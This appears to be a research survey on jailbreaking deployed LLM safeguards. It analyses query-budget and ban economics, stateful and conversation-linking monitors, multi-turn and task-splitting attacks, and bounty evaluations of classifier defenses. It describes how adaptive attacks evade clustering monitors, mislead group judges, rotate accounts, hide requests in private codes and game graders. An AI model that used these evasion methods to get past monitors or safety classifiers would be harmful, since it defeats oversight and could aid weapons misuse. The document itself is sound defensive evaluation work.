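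When an attacker has to query someone else's service, the provider sees every attempt. The queries can still cost very little. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported an automated attack that beat two deployed classifiers using only whether each query was flagged. It took 660,000 queries and about $330 to beat Anthropic's classifier, and 800,000 queries and about $210 to beat OpenAI's. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

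That is 0.05 cents per query or less, so the price of queries gives almost no protection. The exemption from bans matters much more. UK AISI notes that on standard accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The result shows that a patient attacker could defeat these two classifiers without the threat of a ban, but not whether an ordinary customer could have finished the attack.

I think both sides of the dispute are right about different resources. A defense paper shouldn't assume that the attacker runs out of computing power, but it can reasonably assume a limit on queries to a service, provided that the service bans people who send too many bad ones. If the paper relies on those bans, they are part of the defense and need testing too.

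### What a flagged attempt costs

A total query count treats a harmless message and a blocked attack as equally expensive. A more realistic cost model counts flagged queries separately. Suppose the attacker sends $n$ queries, the provider flags $F$ of them and bans an account after $k$ flags, each query costs $c$, and each new account costs $a$ in money and effort. Then the attack costs about

$$c\,n + a\,\frac{F}{k}$$

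Under this model, the attack with the fewest queries may not be the cheapest. If $c$ is 0.05 cents, $a$ is \$1 and $k$ is 10, an attack that sends 1,000 queries and has 900 flagged uses up 90 accounts and costs about \$90. An attack that sends 10,000 queries but has only 100 flagged uses up ten accounts and costs about \$15. A paper that reports only total queries would make the first attack look cheaper.

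We can apply the same model to the UK AISI attack, though the institute doesn't give the share of flagged queries. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and a provider banned accounts after ten flags, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would cost 100 times as much as the queries. If the provider banned accounts after 1,000 flags instead, the attacker would need only 330 accounts, which would double the total cost of the attack.

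Bans leave the repeated-attempts formula intact. If the provider flags every failed attempt, an account lasts for $k$ attempts, and an attacker with $m$ accounts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{mk}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one account and a 63% chance with 100. If the attack learns from failed attempts, the attacker also keeps that knowledge after an account is banned.

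A provider could lower $k$, but that would ban more harmless users, who also get flagged by mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.35% of harmless requests, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year can expect 3.5 flags. If the flags fall at random, about one such user in 300 will reach ten within the year. In practice, the flags would fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous, such as biologists and security researchers.

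Luo and Han point out that, short of a ban, providers may apply tighter filters to accounts with repeated violations. $p$ then falls as flags accumulate, so the simple formula overestimates the attacker's success. Tighter filters also complicate research, because a test account may face a stricter system at the end of an experiment than at the start. This problem was one of the reasons Luo and Han left the most advanced commercial models out of most of their tests.

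Bans do little against attackers who search offline, and in a prompt injection they would hit the victim's account.

### Defenses that watch the query history

An attack that searches for a jailbreak usually sends a long series of similar queries. Detecting that pattern isn't possible for a monitor that checks each query alone, but it is possible for a stateful defense, which keeps a record of earlier queries.

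*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of flagging similar queries to work on image classifiers. In 2019, Chen and others proposed flagging a user whose new image was too similar to their earlier ones, and in 2022 a system called Blacklight extended the comparison across all users. In 2023, an adaptive attack called OARS broke these defenses by learning how far apart its queries had to be to avoid detection.

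Detecting an attack by looking for similar queries is harder with text than with images. An attacker can reword a query freely, so the defense has to compare meanings. Harmless users also often ask the same questions as one another, whereas hardly anyone except an attacker sent an image classifier hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense for language models that keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and answers, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This requires a stable account or identifier, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to avoid it.

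Rotating accounts works well against simple query counts. An attacker who spreads 660,000 queries over a month sends 22,000 a day, which is conspicuous on one account. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is 22 a day each, about what an ordinary user might send. If half the queries were flagged, each account would still collect 11 flags a day, so a strict ban policy could catch the accounts one by one. But a monitor that checks each account separately could not detect that all 1,000 belong to one search. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across all traffic, and says both companies have since developed measures against its attack.

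Sabolić and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring in November 2026. (Three of them had also worked on the UK AISI attack.) They assume an attacker who learns only whether each query was blocked, knows what is public about the defense and can use many accounts. Their defender ignores accounts entirely and pools all queries. The defense, which they adapted from a 2026 design for catching distributed cyberattacks, works as follows:

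1. A classifier judges each query alone, as usual.
2. A second model turns the query into a vector that represents its meaning, and the defense adds it to the group of earlier queries with the most similar vectors, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
3. Once a group has five members, a stronger language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they look like an attack.
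4. If they do, the defense blocks every later query that falls into the group.

The evaluation used two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests, first with the attacks unchanged and then with them adapted to the defense. One adaptation kept the attack's queries from being grouped together. The other allowed grouping but got the model that reads the groups to judge them harmless.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With query history | Adapted to avoid grouping | Adapted to get groups misjudged |
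|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI attack | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The UK AISI attack had a budget of 250,000 queries per request, and PAIR had 9,600. The adapted attacks did better than the original attacks did against the classifier alone, probably because the changes also made the classifier less likely to block them.

The defense did no better when the attacker knew less. In the main tests, the attacker who avoided grouping knew how the defense measures similarity. When the attacker used a different model in place of the defender's, the UK AISI attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time. It also succeeded 94% of the time against a second design, which groups queries by several features at once and had stopped the unchanged attack completely.

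These figures somewhat overstate the danger. An attack counted as a success if the defense let the harmful request through, and nobody checked whether a model would have given a useful answer. The classifiers were general-purpose language models with instructions, whereas companies train theirs for the task. Sabolić and colleagues caution that a defense that links queries without comparing their meaning may not share these weaknesses. But as in earlier retests, the good result against fixed attacks did not hold once the attacker adapted.

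Even so, query history may be worth having, because it stopped the unchanged attacks and attackers must do more work to get past it. UK AISI reports that reproducing its original attack took a researcher at a leading company several weeks, even with help.

The bigger obstacle to deploying such a defense may be that it blocks more harmless requests, 3.5% compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. Sabolić and colleagues think that better instructions for the model that reads the groups could lower the rate, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't measure the resources needed to store and compare all that traffic.

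Pooling queries creates a weakness that per-account bans don't have, because one person's behavior can get other people blocked. In a third attack, the attacker triggered the defense on ordinary topics so that it would refuse harmless questions about them. With 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, the attacker raised the share of harmless requests blocked by about five percentage points. If the provider responds by loosening the defense, jailbreaking becomes easier. If it ties blocks to accounts instead, the attacker can go back to opening new accounts.

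## Attacks spread over several turns or conversations

A query budget treats each attempt as separate. Attackers can also send messages that build on one another, so that none is an attack by itself. Papers use "multi-turn" for at least four different kinds of attack like this, and a monitor needs different information to catch each one.

### Four meanings of "multi-turn"

A multi-turn attack most commonly means a harmful request that builds up within one conversation. Crescendo, an automated attack of this kind, starts with innocent questions and gradually steers toward the forbidden answer. The last message might only ask for more detail on the previous answer, so a monitor that reads only that message would miss the attack. To catch it, the monitor has to read the conversation so far, or at least the model's answer, where the harmful text appears.

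Some papers instead describe an attacker who rewrites a single prompt after each refusal, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues do in SelfGrader's threat model. The prompt that works contains the whole request, so a monitor can catch it by reading one message. A defense that records earlier queries might also notice the failed attempts.

An attacker can also split a task into harmless-looking parts, request them in separate conversations or from separate accounts, and combine the answers elsewhere. Every message and answer may be harmless on its own. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that reliable detection requires linking the conversations and tracking what each one produced.

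Finally, a tool-using agent may read hostile data repeatedly during one task. An agent that sorts 50 emails gives a prompt-injection attacker up to 50 chances. Nothing the user types looks suspicious, so the monitor has to read the incoming data or the agent's actions. It also needs the user's request to tell whether an action belongs to the task.

These situations overlap. In particular, some of the tests below split a task into parts but send all the parts in one conversation.

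### People against single-turn defenses

In 2024, automated single-prompt attacks had success rates near zero against several defenses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four of these defenses through a chat interface. The testers couldn't see the model's weights or output probabilities, and couldn't write the start of its answer. Their attacks covered 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

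One tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If that tester got only a partial answer, a second tester started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both classified it as one.

| Defense, all on Llama-3-8B | People, several turns | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR (the Circuit Breakers method) | 51.7% | 8.3% |
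| LAT, which trains against attacks on internal states | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet, a closed model from the Circuit Breakers team | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own tests) |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense. Cygnet had resisted the automated attacks better than RR, but people broke it more often, so the ranking from the automated attacks was misleading.

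The experiment doesn't show how much the extra turns mattered, because it also replaced programs with people and a fixed number of steps with half an hour of free experimentation. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison for these reasons. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many as they liked and nobody asked them to try with one. In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues later condensed multi-turn human jailbreaks into single prompts that remained effective, so some of them probably didn't need several turns.

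### Automated multi-turn attacks

Automated multi-turn attacks have since improved, but their published success rates are hard to compare. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five of them on 159 HarmBench requests. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 messages to the target. Then they allowed every attack at most ten messages and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

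| Attack | Original settings | Ten messages | Three judges | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last to second. Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last, mostly because its own judge was lenient. GPT-5 was the most robust of the four models in this comparison. With both restrictions, Crescendo still succeeded on 46% to 67% of requests against GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

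Zhang, Wei and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing prompts with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying them. The combined attack outperformed both originals on 19 of 21 models. A defense that withstands every published multi-turn attack may therefore still fail against a simple combination of two of them.

### The equal-attempts comparison

"Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem" (2025) argues that much of the multi-turn advantage disappears when single-turn attackers get the same number of attempts. This is plausible, since an attack that can retry and restart within a conversation has many chances to succeed by luck. *MT-JailBench* can't test this because it includes no single-turn attacks.

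Brown and colleagues ran a suitable experiment, although they were mainly interested in tasks split into parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that small open models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. Every attack could call the target model twelve times per question. PAIR and Adversarial Reasoning each look for a single prompt that works, and Crescendo uses a conversation. In the split-up attack, a small open model divides the question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to the target separately and works out the final answer itself.

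| Target | Plain question | PAIR | Adversarial Reasoning | Crescendo | Split-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 65.3% | 68.4% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 46.0% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 79.3% |
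| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 45.3% |

With the same number of calls, Crescendo had no general advantage. It did better than PAIR on three models and worse on four, and Adversarial Reasoning did better than Crescendo on six of the seven. This supports the 2025 claim, at least for one automated attack.

However, attackers with the same number of calls may not get the same number of attempts. A six-turn conversation uses half the budget, so a multi-turn attacker might get two tries while PAIR gets twelve. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave each attacker one try, whether a conversation or a single prompt, and found that conversations succeeded more often. Both results can be right if a conversation is more likely to succeed than one prompt, but no more likely than as many separate prompts as it has turns.

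The comparison also leaves out human attackers like those in the 2024 study, and long answers, which an attacker could collect piece by piece.

The biggest omission for guardrail design is that none of these success rates depend on what a monitor would have flagged. Twelve rewrites of a forbidden request all contain that request, but the steps of a twelve-step conversation need not, so an attacker may use up fewer accounts with the conversation even if it succeeds no more often.

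Splitting the task succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-5, and 51% after Brown and colleagues trained the small model to write better sub-questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the sub-questions. Some of the lead over jailbreaks may come from guessing, because the small model always picks an answer, while a refused jailbreak scores nothing. On its own, the small model did about as well as chance. On the models that refused less, splitting was no better than the best jailbreak.

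### Splitting across conversations

Brown and colleagues cite the January 2025 explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel as a real case of misuse split across several requests. The perpetrator had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions but never asked directly how to build a bomb.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much an attacker gains just from separating the steps of a harmful project. They divided two projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps and gave the steps to nine models. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the steps, 26% when each step was a new message in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures the more the steps were separated.

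Success meant meeting at least half the items on a checklist, so it didn't require a finished product. The separate conversations probably gave the attacker more messages, because a simulated user kept going in each one until the step was complete. Part of the increase may come from these extra attempts. Splitting didn't help much against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the checklist items for the device.

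### An invented example

Suppose a school offers its students a chatbot that may explain topics and write a sample paragraph, but may not write a whole essay. A student asks in turn for the main arguments about school uniforms, an opening paragraph, a paragraph on cost, "the same for discipline", and a conclusion. Each request is within the rules, but together the answers make an essay.

| The monitor reads | All in one conversation | Five conversations, one account | Five accounts |
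|---|---|---|---|
| One message | A request for one part | A request for one part | A request for one part |
| One message and its answer | One part | One part | One part |
| The whole conversation | The essay | One part | One part |
| The account's history | The essay | The essay | One part |
| All accounts together | The essay | The essay | The essay, mixed with other students' work |

The fourth request means nothing by itself. A monitor that also reads the answer can detect that the request produced a paragraph on discipline, but a paragraph is allowed. In a separate conversation, the student would have to spell out what "the same" means.

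Splitting a task is harder when its parts depend on one another. If the student pastes the first four answers into the last message and asks for a matching conclusion, even a monitor that reads one message at a time sees nearly the whole essay. Isak and Dressman's attacker had the same problem because some later steps needed the output of earlier ones.

Harmless users can look just like the student. A teacher who collects sample paragraphs for a handout would trigger the monitor that checks the account's history. Pooling all accounts causes more false alarms, because the whole class may have the same assignment that week.

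### Cost and false positives

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write the cost of monitoring a conversation as

$$\kappa_{\text{in}}\sum_t v_t+\kappa_{\text{out}}\,s\sum_t o_t$$

At each check $t$, the monitor reads $v_t$ tokens and writes $o_t$ tokens of reasoning and verdict. It averages $s$ such verdicts. The two $\kappa$ terms are the prices of reading and writing a token.

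The first sum grows quickly if the monitor rereads everything. For 20 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 4,000 tokens. Reading each message together with its answer halves the number of checks but not the number of tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 42,000 tokens. For 100 messages, the totals are 20,000 tokens for reading once and about a million for rereading. Checking only after the model's answers roughly halves the rereading total. Asking the monitor to reason at length can matter just as much, because it multiplies the number of tokens the monitor writes by ten to a hundred.

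A monitor that reads one message at a time may not raise fewer false alarms than one that reads the whole conversation. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, and its errors are independent, it interrupts 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations. A monitor that reads the whole history can use context to clear up a misunderstanding, but it also has more text to misread, and one alarming remark stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. A fair comparison therefore allows each monitor to flag the same share of harmless conversations.

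### Monitors that follow a whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues made this comparison with a limit of 10%, using about 6,200 simulated agent runs. In some runs, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests within one conversation, sometimes with harmless requests in between. In others, an agent reads an injection and obeys or refuses it.

They also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. An alarm was "in time" if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the attacker's goal.

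| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up tasks: caught | In time | Injections: caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests | 96% | 17% | Over the limit | – |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Over 99% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model picks from the conversation | 93% | 50% | Over 99% | 90% |

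Reading the whole conversation clearly helped catch split-up tasks. The monitor that read only the latest message still caught 78% of them, partly because many of the agent's individual steps were harmful. A task split into individually harmless parts would be harder to catch.

The monitor that judged requests failed on injections because it reacted to hostile text whether or not the agent obeyed it. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the runs in which the agent had refused. An operator might want to know about those attempts, but if every alarm stops the agent, anyone who can send it a hostile email can halt its work. Each of these runs also contained only one injected task, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who tries many times with different data.

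Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, but 20 of the 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues inspected came after at least some harmful content. How the monitors handle refusals is a bigger problem. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of conversations when the agent refused at the first harmful step.

A limit of 10% is very generous, given that the query-history defense described earlier blocked 3.5% of harmless requests and even that seemed too many. All the attacks were also static. In the main tests, the same model wrote the agent's messages and served as the monitor, though other models gave broadly similar results. Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark doesn't show robustness to an intentional adversary.

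Their figures are in line with the 93% that the designers of the sequential monitor described earlier had reported, but both tests drew on the same collection of split-up tasks. The version that Pratap and colleagues audited flagged only 12% of successful jailbreaks, perhaps partly because it scored each turn and kept a running total:

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is positive if turn $i$ looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary use, and the monitor raises an alarm once $G_i$ passes a threshold. If every turn looks harmless, each $\ell_i$ is zero or negative and the total never rises. In the essay example, five scores near zero would add up to about zero, but a model that read all five answers together could recognize the essay.

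Running totals can still help when the individual steps are slightly suspicious. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and others on an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that just read more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Monitors that link conversations

None of these monitors would catch a task whose parts arrive in separate conversations. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record for each account instead. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. A language model then reads the assistant's answers in each conversation and marks which components they contain, as a row of ones and zeros $v_j$. The account's record is

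$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n$$

so a component counts as soon as any conversation has produced it, and repeats add nothing. Magnet flags the account when the record covers a chosen share of some attack's list. It ignores what users say about their purpose, because an attacker can easily invent a harmless one.

On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of attackers. Magnet caught 75.0%, and a simpler method that gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations caught 72.0%. The last two results are too close to rank, but linking conversations clearly helped. The simpler method was more vulnerable to flooding. In a separate test, when an attacker repeated one conversation's messages 25 times, its detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

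About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but that figure depends on how common attackers are. If half the test cases were attacks, Magnet flagged around 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were an attacker, a provider would get about 500 false alarms for every attacker caught. The false alarm rate for ordinary users may be lower, because the harmless test cases included failed attacks.

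It could also rise over time, since the record never shrinks. If a web developer builds login pages and writes automated emails for years, their record will gradually include much of the list for phishing. Isak and Dressman found little effect when they added harmless conversations to attackers' histories, but that test doesn't measure the effect on innocent users with long histories.

Magnet detects only attacks whose components someone has listed. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who stays on one account and doesn't adapt. They suggest linking accounts by payment details, devices or internet addresses, but haven't tested this.

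## How deployed safeguards are tested

Companies that run chatbots face attackers who adapt, and some pay outsiders to attack their safeguards as a test. The attacker in these tests is usually a person who can send prompts and read replies, works from a fixed list of forbidden questions, and earns a bounty for getting answers. The attacker succeeds by finding a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic chose this goal. Its main concern is people without expertise who want help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They need help with many different steps, need specifics beyond general knowledge, and can't tell whether a technical answer is correct, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of limited use to them.

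Suppose, for example, that a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle. Even without one, the 0.6% figure understates the attacker's chances, because a real attacker could retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere.

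### Why developers count hours

A success rate is only meaningful for a fixed list of attacks, which a bounty doesn't have. Participants send whatever they like, including thousands of hopeless prompts, so the share that succeeds depends heavily on who takes part. The rate can also change abruptly, because nearly every attempt fails until someone finds a universal jailbreak, and then that person nearly always succeeds. Developers therefore try to measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

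OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model. Its stated aim is for an attacker to "need to spend considerable time and effort in order to discover them".

OpenAI also publishes results on fixed sets of attacks. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement on those prompts, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to find a new jailbreak. Fixed sets can also favor the newer model. Attacker models wrote the prompts in the system card's sets to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse.

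Total hours are also an imperfect measure of effort. A hundred people who each spend ten hours are not equivalent to one person who spends 1,000, because that person can keep building on what they learn. If nobody succeeds, the total is only a lower bound on the effort that people like the participants would need. McKenzie and colleagues think human red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) may be a good proxy for attackers of low to medium sophistication, but they warn that a time-limited exercise "could severely overestimate system security".

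### The private bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that Anthropic trains on harmless and harmful conversations written by a language model. To write them, the language model uses a constitution, which is a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. In the 2025 version, one classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the protected model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer at any point.

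Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants knew the system's architecture but had no access to its weights or scores. They had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details from answers by a model without safety training. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's average. For most of the program, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed and try again. A real attacker without expertise wouldn't get this feedback.

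None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when Sharma and colleagues required only half the detail in the unprotected model's answers. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as in the unprotected model's answers, no report contained more than five, and the best participant reached six across all their reports.

The questions varied a lot in difficulty, with the hardest answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Since a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, one very hard question could have been enough to prevent any. But many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grader. Some rephrased the question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers so long that they matched the checklist. The half-detail results therefore probably overstate how much useful information people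 extracted.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because of a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. This is reasonable for an evaluation of classifiers, but the bug would have been just as useful to an attacker as a classifier failure.

The paper's title refers to "thousands of hours" of testing. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The estimate is based on usage logs and calibrated against participants' self-reported hours, which may make it too high.

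Bounty participants spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a large set of automatically generated attacks. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so their results apply only to the prototype.

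Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. I think he is right where one step is the main obstacle to causing harm, since an answer to a question about that step alone could matter a great deal. OpenAI's card for Astra prioritizes widely reusable attacks but also counts narrower failures that enable an important step toward severe harm.

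### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers for a week. The demonstration had eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports both tests:

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
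| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Feedback | Pass or fail for each answer, usually with one retry | Automated grader, available throughout |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Nobody cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed changes for some questions and required the attacker to supply parts of the last answer. HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks.

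Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier because the grader quickly told participants whether an answer was good enough and the classifiers stayed the same all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

The two outcomes are statistically compatible. If one in 339 participants finds a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 similar people has about a 58% chance of finding none. The private result is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger, even before considering the prototype's very high refusal rate.

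### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described weaknesses in the earlier design and tested three replacements. The weaknesses follow from what each classifier reads:

- An input classifier reads the prompt. It can miss a harmful request if the attacker scatters the pieces through a long, harmless-looking text.
- An output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. It can miss harmful content if the prompt sets up a private code that makes the answer look innocent.
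- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, so it has the information it needs to recognize the code.

Disguising a request this way can also make the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor answers, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

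The first replacement used an exchange classifier alone. The second had two stages, with a low-compute exchange classifier screening everything and sending suspicious cases to a better classifier. The third, which is the production system, screens with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal states, and the probe's score also counts toward the final decision. As a result, it needed far less compute than the other three systems, and it flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

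Bounty participants tried to get each system to answer eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. I calculated the 95% intervals in the table.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
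| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per thousand queries. The number found in $n$ thousand queries then follows a Poisson distribution:

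$$\Pr(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}$$

An observed count of 13 in 695 thousand queries is compatible with an expected count between about 6.9 and 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries. An observed count of one in 198 thousand queries is compatible with an expected count between about 0.025 and 5.6, or 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries.

Cunningham and colleagues rank the production system as the most robust of the four, but the intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the first and last systems had the same true vulnerability rate, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 893,000 queries, the last one would have at most one of them about 15% of the time. The production system may well be better, and there are good technical reasons to expect that, but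 these counts are weak evidence for it.

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because queries from motivated people are not independent draws. Someone who notices a small gap will send many variations on it, and may find several vulnerabilities that share one cause. Someone without a good idea may send thousands of prompts that had no chance of working. One talented participant who joins one campaign and skips the next could easily change these counts.

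The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Participants made the 198,000 attempts on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds, which suggests that many were automated or quick retries. More automation tends to lower the success rate per query, even if the guardrail is no better.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. Participants got sample questions with grading checklists, which should have helped them. They no longer had to use credits for their queries, which may have encouraged more low-effort attempts. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the eight. An attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so lower rewards for such attacks could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found.

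The hours don't show a clear trend either. Participants reported taking 27 hours on average to find each of the four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half the detail. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average to find in the two-stage system, and the only one in the production system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system had the longest time to a first vulnerability, but an early find is less likely in a smaller campaign because fewer people are looking.

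No bounty participant found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest evidence that a bounty can miss attacks that better-equipped attackers find. A month after the paper, UK AISI published its automated attack, which needed only one bit of feedback per query.

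### Testers with more access

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), are among the outside testers who get help that bounty participants don't. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, which have included joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, and both have tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

One advantage testers can have is knowing exactly what the developer wants to block. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cybersecurity requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Another advantage is being able to keep trying after failed attempts, as UK AISI could because it was exempt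 from bans.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes private testing by four red-teaming companies, which used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Many had worked on earlier launches and knew OpenAI's policies and grading criteria. In the STACK experiments described earlier, attackers with this kind of feedback did much better than those who prepared their attacks elsewhere. OpenAI's criteria required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden tasks without making the model much worse at them, and none of the four companies found one that met the criteria.

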